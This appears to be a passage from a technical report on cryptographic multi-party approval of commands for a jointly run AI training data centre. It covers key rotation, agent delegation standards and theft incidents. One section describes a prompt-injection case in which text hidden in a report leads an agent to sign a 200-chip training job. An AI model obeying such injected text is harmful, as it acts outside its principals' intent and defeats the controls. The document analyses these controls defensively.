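Departures are common. IANA's ceremony agendas from 2022 to 2025 include 14 replacements of outside representatives, among 21 positions. ICANN can replace representatives easily because a departing officer hands over a deposit-box key, while the card stays in the safe and the root key doesn't change. The same feature makes ICANN's arrangement unsuitable for the data centre. Sigstore's key holders take their keys with them when they leave, so the project has to change its root file. In January 2023 someone opened a request for Sigstore to evaluate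 term limits for key holders.

Suppose E leaves the group that controls the data centre. If the four remaining members don't find a replacement, they can still require three signatures, but the share of commands that get through in time falls from 99.1% to 94.8%, on the earlier assumptions about how reliably members answer. If they require only two, the yearly risk of forgery rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. They would do better to admit a new member, F, but how they do that depends on where the receiver keeps its public keys.

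**The keys are part of the circuit.** In Petrie's off-switch, the manufacturer builds the public keys into the chip, which prevents anyone from installing the wrong ones later. If the circuit contains five separate keys, including E's but not F's, the chip will always accept E's signature and never F's. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage from a theft, and this would also let the manufacturer leave E's key out of new chips. E would keep its vote on the old chips, but these would gradually matter less. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites an estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears.

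Some of Petrie's alternative circuits use a secret shared between the chip and whoever authorises it, instead of a public key. A joint group should avoid giving each member a copy of such secrets, because any member could then issue licences alone, even after leaving.

**The members share one threshold key.** The public key can then stay in the circuit when the membership changes. The members reshare the private key, as drand does when its membership changes, without anyone assembling it. In the earlier toy example, the secret curve was x² + 2x + 7 and the private key was 7. A, B and D each treat their own share as a secret and split it among the new membership of A, B, C, D and F. Each of these five combines the pieces it receives, using the same weights that A, B and D would use to sign. The results lie on a new curve that still has the value 7 at zero, for example 4x² + 3x + 7.

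E's old share is 42. Combining it with the new shares of A and B, which are 14 and 29, gives about −6.3 instead of 7, so old and new shares don't work together. But the old shares still work with each other. The old shares of C, D and E are 22, 31 and 42, and with the weights 10, −15 and 6 they give 220 − 465 + 252 = 7. Three people who kept their old shares can therefore sign a command that every chip will accept.

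If C and D are still members but secretly kept their old shares, they can combine them with E's and sign as if E had never left. Under a k-of-n rule, a departure is effective only if the members destroy at least n − k + 1 of the old shares, which is three of the five here. No message can prove that someone has deleted every copy of a share. The members could keep their shares in hardware security modules that erase old ones, but they would have to trust the modules and know that nobody had copied a share beforehand.

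For drand, three such people in a group of five could calculate future random numbers early. For A to E, they could order anything.

**The receiver has a list that the members can change.** Sigstore does this, following a specification called The Update Framework (TUF). Version 1 of the root file lists the keys of A to E. Version 2 replaces E with F, and it must carry enough signatures from keys on the old list to show that the existing members agreed to the change, and enough from keys on the new list to show that the new members can use their keys. Software that missed several versions has to install them in order. Once the receiver has version 2, it rejects signatures made with E's key, whether or not E deleted it.

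A receiver that has been offline still has version 1 of the list. If C, D and E have all left by then and kept their keys, they can sign a false version 2 naming anyone they like, and the receiver will accept it if it arrives before the real one. Old keys are dangerous under this approach too, but only to machines that missed the change. After a long outage, the organisations should send someone to check the list on the receiver before the receiver accepts any commands.

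The command that changes the list is also the most valuable one to forge. A thief who forged a start command would get one training run, but a thief who forged a new list could issue every later command and shut out the rightful owners. The root system's waiting period is a good model for a defence. The receiver could display a new member's key for 30 days before counting its signatures, so that the other members have time to object.

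Removing a member should take effect at once if a thief has its key, but quick removal is easy to abuse. Suppose there are five members, and any majority of the current members can remove another. A, B and C remove D and then E. Two of the three remaining members are now a majority, so A and B can remove C. The organisations can prevent C's removal by never letting the number of required signatures fall below three. They could also let a removed member send stop commands for another 30 days, so that A, B and C can't expel D just before starting a run that D would have stopped.

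Changes to the member list can also fail because of ordinary software incompatibility. Sigstore's *New TUF Trust Root and Client Compatibility* reports that the project's Rust software could not read a new trust root, and that users of an older version of the signing tool Cosign had to update. A receiver that could not read a new list would keep trusting the old members until somebody noticed.

### Changing the algorithm

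A key can also become unsafe because someone finds a better way to attack the mathematics behind it. The organisations can't know when that will happen, so they need to have a replacement signing method ready.

An orderly change of signing key can take years. ICANN intends to replace the 2048-bit RSA root key with an ECDSA key, which produces much shorter signatures. It plans to generate the first ECDSA root key in 2027, publish it alongside the RSA key for about two years, and remove the RSA key in 2029. ICANN's security advisory committee asked why this takes two years when resolvers need only 30 days to accept a new key automatically. ICANN replied that many resolvers don't accept new keys automatically, so their operators have to install them by hand or wait for a software release.

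During the overlap, answers from the root servers must carry both kinds of signature, and large answers cause delays. To keep the answers smaller, ICANN will shorten the RSA working keys, which sign the root zone itself, from 2048 bits to 1536. This was the most disputed part of the proposal. Critics estimated that the shorter keys reduce the security level from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96, so an attack would take between 65,000 and 4 million times less work. ICANN answered that each working key is exposed for only about 110 days, too short for an attack with current capabilities.

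The advisory committee accepted the shorter keys but wanted an independent estimate of the cost of breaking one in 110 days. Keys of this length will be in use for about three years under the plan, so the estimate would need updating as attackers' capabilities grow.

For each quarter, ICANN prepares signatures for moving to the next stage, staying at the current one and returning to the previous one, in case resolvers fail. Commenters objected that someone could replay the signatures for an earlier stage after the system had moved on. A to E would face the same risk if they signed an emergency return to their old algorithm in advance. Anyone who had broken that algorithm could use the command to bring it back, so the command should expire within days.

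The organisations also have to decide which signatures the receiver accepts during the overlap. If either kind is enough, the system is only as safe as the weaker method until that method is switched off. If the receiver requires both, an attacker has to break both, but a member that hasn't installed the new software can't approve anything. With five members and a few receivers, requiring both is practical after a short trial. *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) lists a similar option, certificates that carry two signatures but that older software can still read.

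Resharing can't change the algorithm, because the new shares belong to the same key. In 2023 the League of Entropy introduced a fast version of drand called fastnet, then found that one of its hashing steps didn't follow the published standard. The League had to start another network, quicknet, with a new public key, and users had to move to it.

Chips with keys built into their circuits can't make such a move. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security block in each chip, using different algorithms, some of which should resist quantum computers. An attacker who breaks one algorithm gains little if only a minority of blocks rely on it, but the organisations have to guard a separate signing key for each algorithm.

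Old records also need protection, because if someone breaks RSA in 2030, they can forge a signature that appears to show B approving a run in 2026. The organisations could still tell real approvals from forged ones by checking the log entries from 2026, provided the log's own signatures hold. A to E should therefore sign the log's latest root with the new algorithm before they retire the old one. A single signature from each organisation then covers every earlier entry.

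## Current practice in signing AI agents' actions across organisations

Companies already run AI agents that sign their requests to other companies' computers. Most of these signatures identify only the service that sent the request. Proof of what somebody authorised the agent to do is much rarer, and joint approval by several organisations, which A to E need for their data centre, is rarer still.

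The table shows how far each kind of signature had progressed by late 2026. A working-group draft is one that a group within the IETF has adopted and is revising. Anyone can publish an individual draft, which has no official standing.

| What someone signs | Status in late 2026 | What the signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests from agents | Deployed by several companies, based on a published standard; the rules for agents are a working-group draft | Which service sent the request |
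| Descriptions of agents | Published industry specification | Who published the description |
| Permissions to buy | Published industry specification | What the buyer authorised |
| Decisions to allow or refuse an action | Individual draft | Who decided, and under which policy |
| Permissions that cover every tool an agent uses | Research prototype | What the agent may do, and until when |
| Receipts from the service that acted | Research prototype | What the service observed |

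### A permission that another organisation can check

Suppose B wants its purchasing agent to order chips from a supplier. B is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. A signed delegation has four steps:

1. B signs a permission that names the agent's public key, the goods, a limit of $20,000 and an expiry date.
2. The agent sends the supplier this permission and an order signed with the agent's own key.
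3. The supplier checks both signatures. It also confirms that the permission covers the order, has not expired and is not on B's list of revoked permissions.
4. The supplier accepts the order and keeps both documents as evidence.

If the permission didn't name the agent's key, anyone who copied the permission could use it. Many access tokens in OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account, have this weakness. A published extension from 2023 ties a token to a key. An individual draft, *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (2026), would do so with signed web requests.

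In *Agent Identity Framework*, another individual draft, Sharif (2026) objects that OAuth identifies an application but not the agents running inside it. If B runs ten purchasing agents in one application, the records don't show which of them placed an order, and revoking the application's access stops all ten. Sharif proposes giving each running agent its own credential.

The supplier also needs its own limits, because some agents carry no permission. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) points out that an agent using a customer's ordinary browser may look just like the customer. He advises services to cap what any visitor can do and to ask the person again before anything unusual or irreversible.

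### A limit that changed during the negotiation

The supplier has to check the agent's permission when it accepts the order, not when the conversation begins. In Reid and colleagues' hypothetical purchase, described earlier, the agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it missed the cut from $20,000 to $10,000. If it then closed the deal for $14,000, it would exceed its new limit, but a supplier that had checked only at the start would still accept the order.

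An expiry date would not have helped if the permission lasted a week. If B had issued one-hour permissions, the agent would have needed a new one, with the lower limit, to close the deal. Alternatively, the supplier could have checked the current limit with B's system just before accepting. Either measure would have let the supplier catch the error that B's agent missed.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent ask its principal to confirm the final terms, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. A confirmation step inside the agent fails if the agent skips it. A cooling-off period works even with a faulty agent, but it also delays correct purchases.

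Even a last-minute check leaves a small gap, because B might lower the limit just after the supplier checks it. *TrustBound* (2026), a research prototype for payments by agents, requires a coordinator to claim the money in one indivisible step before any work starts. Withdrawing an allowance prevents new claims but doesn't cancel earlier ones. If an agent has claimed $300 for a $500 trip, the $300 stays reserved, because the agent may already have spent it. By the same rule, a $14,000 claim would stand only if the agent made it before B's correction.

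### Authority that narrows at each step

The purchasing agent might hand part of its job to a second agent, which might use a third. Sharif calls the resulting sequence, from the principal to the service, a delegation chain. An agent must not be able to pass on more authority than it has.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, a design for enforcing signed permissions on AI agents, sets out a rule for this. He calls the permissions mandates, after the Italian legal contract under which one person acts for another. A sub-mandate is valid only if it is no broader than its parent in any of four respects:

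| | B's mandate to its purchasing agent | A valid sub-mandate | An invalid sub-mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Order chips and cables | Order cables | Order cables and servers |
| Conditions | Office hours only | Office hours only, from one named supplier | Any time |
| Expiry | Friday | Wednesday | The following Monday |
| Human confirmation | Required | Required | Not required |

The supplier has to verify every signature in the chain and compare each mandate with the one before it, because the last mandate may look reasonable but still exceed what an agent in the middle was allowed to pass on.

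A rule that no helper may have a higher limit than its parent does not cap total spending. If the purchasing agent has $10,000 and gives three helpers a limit of $10,000 each, together they can spend $30,000. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for AI agents, prevents this by subtracting each helper's allowance from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could give a helper minus $5,000 and raise its own allowance by $5,000. The next version fixed this.

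Concordat does the subtraction inside the program that runs the agents, where a supplier in another organisation can't see it. To check the subtraction, the supplier would need a shared ledger or signed records of each split. Racioppi lists how spending quotas interact with delegation as an open design question.

B could avoid these problems by forbidding its agent to delegate. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol from ChainIT, whose payment controls were described earlier, forbids delegation in a worked example. A company's agent may pay approved vendors within limits of $5,000 and $25,000. When it proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, two authorised people must approve the payment, and the system checks the current policy again before allowing it. The agent's limits stay the same for later payments.

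### Checking every tool call

Mandato enforces its mandates with a proxy, a program that relays messages between agents and the tools they use. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used format for tool calls. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so an agent can't bypass it.

For each call, the proxy verifies the chain of mandates and checks whether the mandates allow the tool and its settings. It then permits the call, refuses it or holds it until a person confirms it. No language model takes part in the decision. If the proxy's list of revoked mandates is too old, it refuses the call.

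The proxy records every decision, including refusals, in a hash chain, and an outside authority timestamps the chain at intervals. If B refuses a call and later approves it, the approval becomes a new entry and the refusal stays visible. Racioppi acknowledges that whoever operates the proxy could suppress entries before the next timestamp. With hourly timestamps, the operator could suppress up to an hour of records.

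Mandato was still under construction when Racioppi described its planned evaluation in August 2026, so there were no results. The plan's target for speed is that, for 95% of automatically approved calls, the added delay should be no more than 5% of the tools' median running time, or 100 ms if the median is two seconds. The log should also contain every call, even if parts of the system crash. Racioppi intends to measure how long people take to confirm a call and how often they abandon the task, because confirmation is of little use if people bypass it.

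Mandato's current model covers only mandates from a single authority. If organisations B and C both gave mandates to one agent, Mandato would have no settled way to resolve conflicting quotas or to pass a revocation from one organisation to the other. Organisations A to E would have to solve these problems themselves and add a k-of-n rule.

### Who holds the key to a receipt

A mandate shows what B allowed, but in a dispute the parties may also need to prove what the proxy decided. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt format for this purpose. Each receipt records the tool, the decision and the time, and can include a hash of the policy in force. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check it offline. The specification is an individual draft, and its April version expired on 27 October 2026.

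The component that makes the access decision holds the signing key. This is typically a proxy between the agent and the tool server, and Figuera points out that it signs on behalf of whoever operates it. If B runs the proxy for its own agents, B can sign a false record of what they did. If the supplier runs it, the receipt is closer to one from Sello, in which the receiving service signs. The receipt's format is the same either way, so an auditor has to find out who controls the key before relying on it.

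If B and the supplier both issue receipts, they can match the receipts by an action reference, which is a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions it requires and the time. The hash doesn't necessarily cover the quantity, so a receipt for 10 chips and one for 100 could have the same reference. To find the discrepancy, they would have to compare the hashes of the full requests, which the format allows but does not require.

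Farley also addresses a commercial drawback of signed permissions. A supplier that sees a limit of $20,000 has a reason to ask for $20,000. Farley's spending receipt confirms that a purchase is within budget but gives only a rough range for how much of the budget is in use, such as less than 25%. The supplier can no longer check the limit and has to trust the issuer of the receipt.

### Signed web requests

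The most widely used agent signatures link a request to an operator's web address but don't cover delegation. Websites have long recognised automated visitors by a name the visitor supplies, which anyone can copy, or by network address, which several customers of a cloud company may share. Under web-bot authentication, an agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address and signs each request with a matching private key. The website fetches the public keys, checks the signature and can then allow, limit or block requests linked to that address.

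According to the working-group draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol deliberately doesn't identify the person behind the agent. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individuals, because websites could use such keys to track people.

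The signature may also cover only the website's name and the address of the keys. Agents can sign the page address and a hash of the message body too, but they don't have to. If they sign only the minimum, someone who sees a signed request to read a price list could attach the same signature to an order on that website until the signature expires. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused nonces, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. The minimum signature is enough to recognise a regular visitor, but it wouldn't protect the number of chips in a start command.

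The draft provides no way to revoke a key. An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from the published list, but websites may keep using stored copies, for up to a day in the draft's example. They must also keep their copies when they can't reach the list, so that an operator's outage doesn't disable all its agents. A thief might gain time by blocking access to the list, as with the data centre's stored keys.

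A request can carry several signatures. In one example, Alice's agent signs a request and sends it through a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The second signature shows that the browser forwarded the request, but not that the agent authorised it to. Meunier and Major state that such signatures don't express authorisation, delegation or consent. If A, B and D all signed one web request, their signatures would count as joint approval only under a separate agreement.

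Companies began using the protocol more than a year before the IETF group adopted it on 1 September 2026. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and was accepting signatures by July. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its requests and advises websites to keep using network addresses as their main check. Amazon's agent service signs with its own key, and Amazon plans to add separate keys for its customers. Until it does, a website can tell from the signature that a request came through Amazon but not which customer sent it.

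*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and that few carried a signature by the end of the month. In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) still described requests as reaching servers through intermediaries that hide the user.

### Signed descriptions and signed purchases

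Two protocols that Google launched in 2025 deal with other parts of the exchange. Agent2Agent (A2A), now a Linux Foundation project, lets agents from different companies find and message one another. Each agent has a card, a file that lists its skills, its web address and how to log in. Since version 0.3, the publisher can choose to sign the card. If B's agent already knows the supplier's public key, a signed card prevents an impostor from substituting a different address. The signature doesn't show that the supplier's agent works as described, or that anyone has authorised a particular order.

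The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is closer to signed delegation. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs a mandate for the exact goods and price, while a buyer who will be absent signs one in advance with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The industrial command draft also distinguishes approving one action from granting a standing permission.

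*TrustBound*, which uses AP2's software to verify mandates, reads the price only from the shop's signed checkout. If the signed checkout is for $200 but the data sent alongside it give the price as $1, *TrustBound* rejects the mismatch. A service could easily make the mistake of comparing the $1 with the buyer's limit, and so approve a purchase the buyer never allowed. The rule is *TrustBound*'s own addition, so other software that uses AP2 may lack it.

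In early 2026, NIST asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to these agents. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements, so A to E can't yet build to it.

### Why services don't issue receipts

Signed requests spread quickly because the websites that check them benefit at once. Rijo notes that Cloudflare began accepting signatures the same day it opened a service for charging automated visitors, which works only if the website knows who is visiting. A service has less incentive to issue receipts, because it bears the expense of producing them, while the agent's owner gets most of the benefit and may later use them as evidence against the service.

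Figuera, who put Sello's adoption at zero in 2026, suggests three things that might change this:

- **Regulation.** The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems and obliges the organisations that use them to keep the logs for six months. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. A company could presumably meet them with its own logs, so they would help Sello only if regulators asked for receipts signed by the other side.
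- **Payment.** Payment systems for agents could pay only those services that issue receipts. This looks like the strongest incentive, because a service that refused would lose money immediately, but the payment companies would have to be willing to turn away business.
- **Trust.** Buyers might pay more to services that issue receipts. They would first have to understand what a receipt is worth, which Figuera expects to take time.

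In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection. A server without these may still require a password, but an organisation that wanted signed evidence from the tools its agents use would currently get it from almost none of them. Sharif doubts that voluntary adoption will work. Encrypted web connections became nearly universal only after browsers and cloud companies enforced them, and Sharif expects agent identity to follow the same path. Sharif works for a security company and is arguing for such measures.

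Incompatible standards are another obstacle. Reid and colleagues warn that Microsoft, Amazon and Google may adopt different standards for agents or implement the same one differently. They add that no institution is clearly responsible for making the companies' identity systems work together. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, however, Flanagan (2026) finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than the number of new groups might suggest. Products that follow the same standard can still differ. For example, web-bot authentication has changed the format in which a request gives the address of its keys, but some agents still send the old format, which websites may accept but don't have to.

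A to E could agree on one format for their own commands, but their suppliers may use others. A gateway could translate between formats, though translating a signed permission changes its bytes and invalidates the signature. The gateway would have to sign the new version itself, and the supplier would then have to trust the gateway about what B approved, unless the supplier also kept B's original and could read it.

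## Incidents in which keys were stolen or signers approved the wrong thing

In four large incidents since 2022, computers acted on validly signed requests that the signing keys' rightful owners never meant to make. Victims or investigators have published accounts of all four. Three of the victims handled cryptocurrency, where anyone who can produce the right signatures can move the money.

| Incident | Signatures needed | Loss | Time from first misuse to detection |
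|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | Five of nine | About $620 million | Six days |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | One | Email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations | About a month |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Three | About $1.5 billion | About half an hour |
| Binance, October 2026 | Binance's first notice gives no number | About $6.3 billion | Less than four hours |

### Ronin: nine signers that were not separate

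Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and the Ethereum blockchain through a bridge, which released funds when five of nine validators signed. Sky Mavis, the company that makes the game, ran four of these validators, so an intruder at Sky Mavis needed only one more signature.

Sky Mavis later said the fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation with its own validator. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO let the company sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022, attackers who had broken in through a Sky Mavis employee used that permission to obtain the DAO's signature.

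Under the earlier rule for shared suppliers, if one break-in can yield c signatures, the number required, k, must be greater than c. At Ronin both were five. Sky Mavis responded by raising k to eight. An expiry date on the DAO's permission would have left the attackers one signature short without making the bridge any easier to block.

The blockchain recorded the theft publicly straight away, but Sky Mavis learned of it only six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Organisations A to E could also take a week to discover an attack if nobody read their log, even if the log was perfect.

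### Microsoft: a consumer key that opened business email

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a short signed statement of which account the holder may use. In 2023, attackers whom Microsoft traced to China had a copy of a key that signs these tokens, so they could forge them. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case.

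The stolen key dated from 2016 and was meant only for personal accounts. Microsoft's business email accepted it because the software checked that the signature was genuine but not whether the key was authorised for business accounts. Microsoft had also stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to an outage. When the board published its report in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the attackers had obtained the key.

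The State Department's security staff found the intrusion using an alert they had written themselves and detailed logs for which the department paid extra. The attackers made their tokens outside Microsoft's systems, so if every token had needed a receipt from an outside log, theirs would either have been rejected or have left an entry in that log. A data centre with 50 start commands a year can wait seconds for each receipt, though a service that issues tokens to hundreds of millions of people could hardly do so.

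The most direct safeguard is the receiver's list of which keys count towards which commands. If B's key may approve only stops, the receiver has to reject it on a rule change, even if the signature is genuine.

### Bybit: three people approved a command they had not seen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether in a wallet that required three people's signatures. The signers prepared transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. Investigators found that attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the page's code.

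On 21 February 2025 the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between two of Bybit's wallets. The altered page sent their signing devices a different transaction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. The change to the page affected only Bybit, and the attackers removed it about two minutes after the theft began. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said he had not fully checked the details on his device. He learned of the loss about half an hour later, when a colleague phoned him.

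Nobody stole a key from Bybit, and all three signatures were genuine. The signers had separate keys and devices, but they all relied on the same web page to show them what they were signing. In terms of the earlier calculation, a single supplier served every signer, and no value of k protects against that.

### Binance: permission to install software

Attackers who stole from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, reached a service that submits withdrawals and used it to submit their own. They may not have needed to deceive any signer. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published a few hours after the theft, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked.

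The attackers prepared for months. In June an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of a common software tool, according to Binance's report of 3 November, quoted in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September a second engineer attended a fake job interview and installed a malicious "assignment" on his work computer.

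On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token that allowed its user to deploy containers (self-contained packages of software). On 29 October the attackers used this permission to run their own program. Within four minutes, five Binance wallets sent them 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

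The last unauthorised transfer in the Binance theft came nearly four hours after the first, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Suspending withdrawals did not block every route, and Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations while the theft continued. It got about $2.85 billion of the assets frozen. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

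A narrower deployment permission, or a rule that two people must approve any new software that can reach the wallets, would have helped most. The same weakness could defeat A to E. If one administrator can install software on the receiver, that person can remove the signature check. A software update should therefore need at least as many signatures as the most heavily protected command. The organisations should also rehearse revoking a permission before they have to do it during an attack.

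### The dispute over Binance's AI tool

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI is "just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Landymore (2026) blames the staff in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means letting an AI system write software without checking its work closely.

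Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagrees with Zhao's emphasis. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says that fake recruiters, malicious files and reused credentials are old methods, and that "none of it required a model". He considers the attackers' use of the victim's own AI tool to be new, and calls this the first large incident on the public record to involve that danger.

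Segal's reading fits the reported facts best. Zhao's remark may be true of hacking in general, but the steps Binance described did not require the attackers to have their own AI. Landymore's headline is also stronger than the timeline supports, because the second engineer thought he was taking a job test, and candidates often have to run unfamiliar software in coding tests.

The tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others with access to the wallets. Muncaster does not explain how. The tool may have had logins to other machines, or engineers may have trusted whatever came from it, and these problems need different remedies. In either case, the deployment token allowed the attackers to use their access to an engineer's computer to take $6.3 billion.

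### Failure modes without a failure rate

These cases show ways that signing systems fail, including some a designer might not have thought of. A to E can't use them to estimate how often failures happen, because that would also require counting the systems nobody attacked, the attacks that failed and the thefts that victims kept quiet. The four incidents therefore add no support for the 5% yearly risk of theft used in the earlier calculations.

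Even a company's own count is hard to interpret. Binance said it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. One successful attack in 58 attempts would be a failure rate of under 2%, but the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Binance detected the June intrusion and replaced the computer, which might have looked like a successful defence at the time, although the attackers had already learned what they needed for the October attack.

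Cryptocurrency also attracts an unusual kind of attacker. A thief gets paid within minutes and the victim usually can't reverse the payment, so the thief has little reason to hide the attack after moving the money, and the loss reveals it.

Somebody who forged a start command for the data centre might want to train a model without anyone ever noticing. The Microsoft case is the better guide to that danger because those attackers wanted to keep reading email, and nothing went missing. Detection took a month, which is long enough to finish many training runs.

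### A hijacked agent with valid authority

A valid signature proves only that somebody used a key. Bybit's signers, for example, used their keys to sign a command they didn't understand. The same is true when the key belongs to an AI agent, and in that case the attacker may not need to break into a computer.

Suppose A's agent holds the advance permission described earlier, for jobs of up to 200 chips until midnight. The agent reads a technical report in which an attacker has hidden the sentence "Start a 200-chip job with the following code". This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model can mistake text it was given to read for instructions to follow. The agent signs the command with its own key. The receiver checks the signature, the limit and the expiry time, finds nothing wrong and starts the job, and the log records all of this accurately.

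No key has leaked, so replacing the agent's key would not help. A compromised agent can do anything its authority covers, and the organisations can only limit that authority. A joint approval rule helps more when the signers work differently from one another. If all five organisations use similar agents to approve commands, and those agents read the same report, a sentence hidden in it might lead all five to sign the wrong command.

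*AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes a protocol that gives an agent a separate key for each permitted action. B keeps one secret, called the root. A formula derives a second secret from the root for each area of work, then combines that second secret with an exact description of one action to derive a key for that action alone. The description includes the operation, the resources, the time window and any limits. The agent receives only the final key, which does not reveal the root or the keys for other actions.

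A hijacked agent with the key for one 150-chip job therefore can't authorise a 2,000-chip job. It could still replay the 150-chip job unless the receiver records which actions have been used, as McPhillips warns. An attacker also gains more by hijacking an agent that may request new keys, because the attacker can then ask for every key within the agent's allowance.

### Showing signers what they sign

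One response to the Bybit case is to give each signer a separate device that displays the exact command. The device should generate the display from the bytes it is about to sign, so that a compromised web page can't show the signer one command and submit another for signing.

Bybit's signers already had separate devices, but these displayed technical data that was hard to interpret. A useful device has to translate the command into plain words, such as "Start a training run on 2,000 chips in the northern data centre". That is difficult for a cryptocurrency wallet, which may have to display almost any program, but easier for A to E, who send only three kinds of command. The training code would still appear as a hash, which means nothing to a person without something to compare it with.

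At Bybit, the attackers swapped the transaction before the three signers approved it, so all three signatures were tied to the hash of the malicious transaction. Tying each approval to the command's hash would not have stopped the theft by itself, because it only prevents swaps made after signing.

The hash becomes useful if the signer computes the expected hash independently. Officer B could enter the intended command into a program maintained by B's own staff, on a computer that never loads A's web page, and compare the result with the hash on the signing device. At Bybit, the two hashes would have differed. Each comparison takes a minute, and officers may stop checking carefully after a hundred matches, so B's software should block the signature when the hashes differ instead of relying on the officer to notice.

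None of this would have helped with Microsoft's tokens, which the thief signed without asking anyone.

### Narrow permissions and waiting periods

Narrower permissions would have helped in more of the cases. The Axie DAO's permission stayed active for three months after it was needed, and the deployment token at Binance probably gave more access than its owner's daily work required. But narrowing a permission doesn't help unless the limit is enforced, as the case of Microsoft's consumer key showed.

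A limit on the total amount sent over time reduces losses even when every other safeguard fails. If Binance's wallets had been unable to send more than $100 million an hour, the loss over four hours would have been about $400 million instead of $6.3 billion, but customers would have had to wait on busy days. The limit would also have to be in a component that the attackers' program could not alter, preferably the one that holds the keys.

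A one-day waiting period might have let Bybit's signers discover their mistake, but only if somebody had examined the pending transaction. Zhou learned of the theft because the ether was gone, and during a waiting period it would still have been there. Time alone achieves little, since the Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days even though the evidence was public. A waiting period therefore needs somebody assigned to inspect each pending command, with the power to cancel it.

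For A to E, that person could work for an organisation that did not sign, and could use that organisation's own software to decode a pending rule change and check whether it matches its description. The organisations then have to decide whether one objection cancels the change or only delays it until a second vote.

### When circumstances change after signing

A command can also go wrong when nobody has stolen a key or approved the wrong thing. McPhillips gives the example of a robot with a signed instruction to pick up trolley 4 at bay 7. Before the robot arrives, somebody moves the trolley to bay 4. The signature still proves who gave the instruction and that nobody has altered it, but carrying it out could now be useless or dangerous.

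AgentEnvelope therefore separates whether the signature is valid from what McPhillips calls legitimacy, meaning whether the command is still acceptable given the current facts and policy. In the example, a separate program called an evaluator receives a sensor reading that the trolley is at bay 4, compares the reading with the assumption stored with the command, and reports that the signature is valid but the action is refused.

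The draft's example shows why an expiry time isn't enough. At 18:28:45 the system records an assumption, valid for five minutes, that the trolley is at bay 7. A reading that contradicts this arrives 81 seconds later. A receiver that checked only the expiry time would have kept sending the robot to the wrong bay for over three more minutes.

For a start command, the organisations could add a field that lists what they assumed, because the rule version in the envelope only detects changes to the rules. A, B and D might approve a run on Monday on the assumptions that the hospital needs no more than 500 chips and that the latest safety test found no serious problem. If a new test finds a serious problem on Tuesday, the receiver refuses the command even though all three signatures are still valid.

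McPhillips advises against relying on whatever carries out the command to supply the facts. A hijacked robot could report that the trolley was still at bay 7. The evidence should come from sources sufficiently independent of the robot, but the draft leaves each user to define what counts as sufficient. In the data centre, A runs the building and probably most of its sensors, so B to E would want at least one meter of their own.

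The draft also recommends that the evaluator always reach the same decision given the same evidence, policy and time. An auditor can then rerun an old decision and compare the results, although this does not show whether the sensor was right.

Each added condition can also block a good command. A false reading that the hospital needs every chip would block a legitimate training run. The organisations can tolerate that for a start command, but a stop command should not depend on any condition, because somebody could falsify a sensor reading to keep a dangerous run going.

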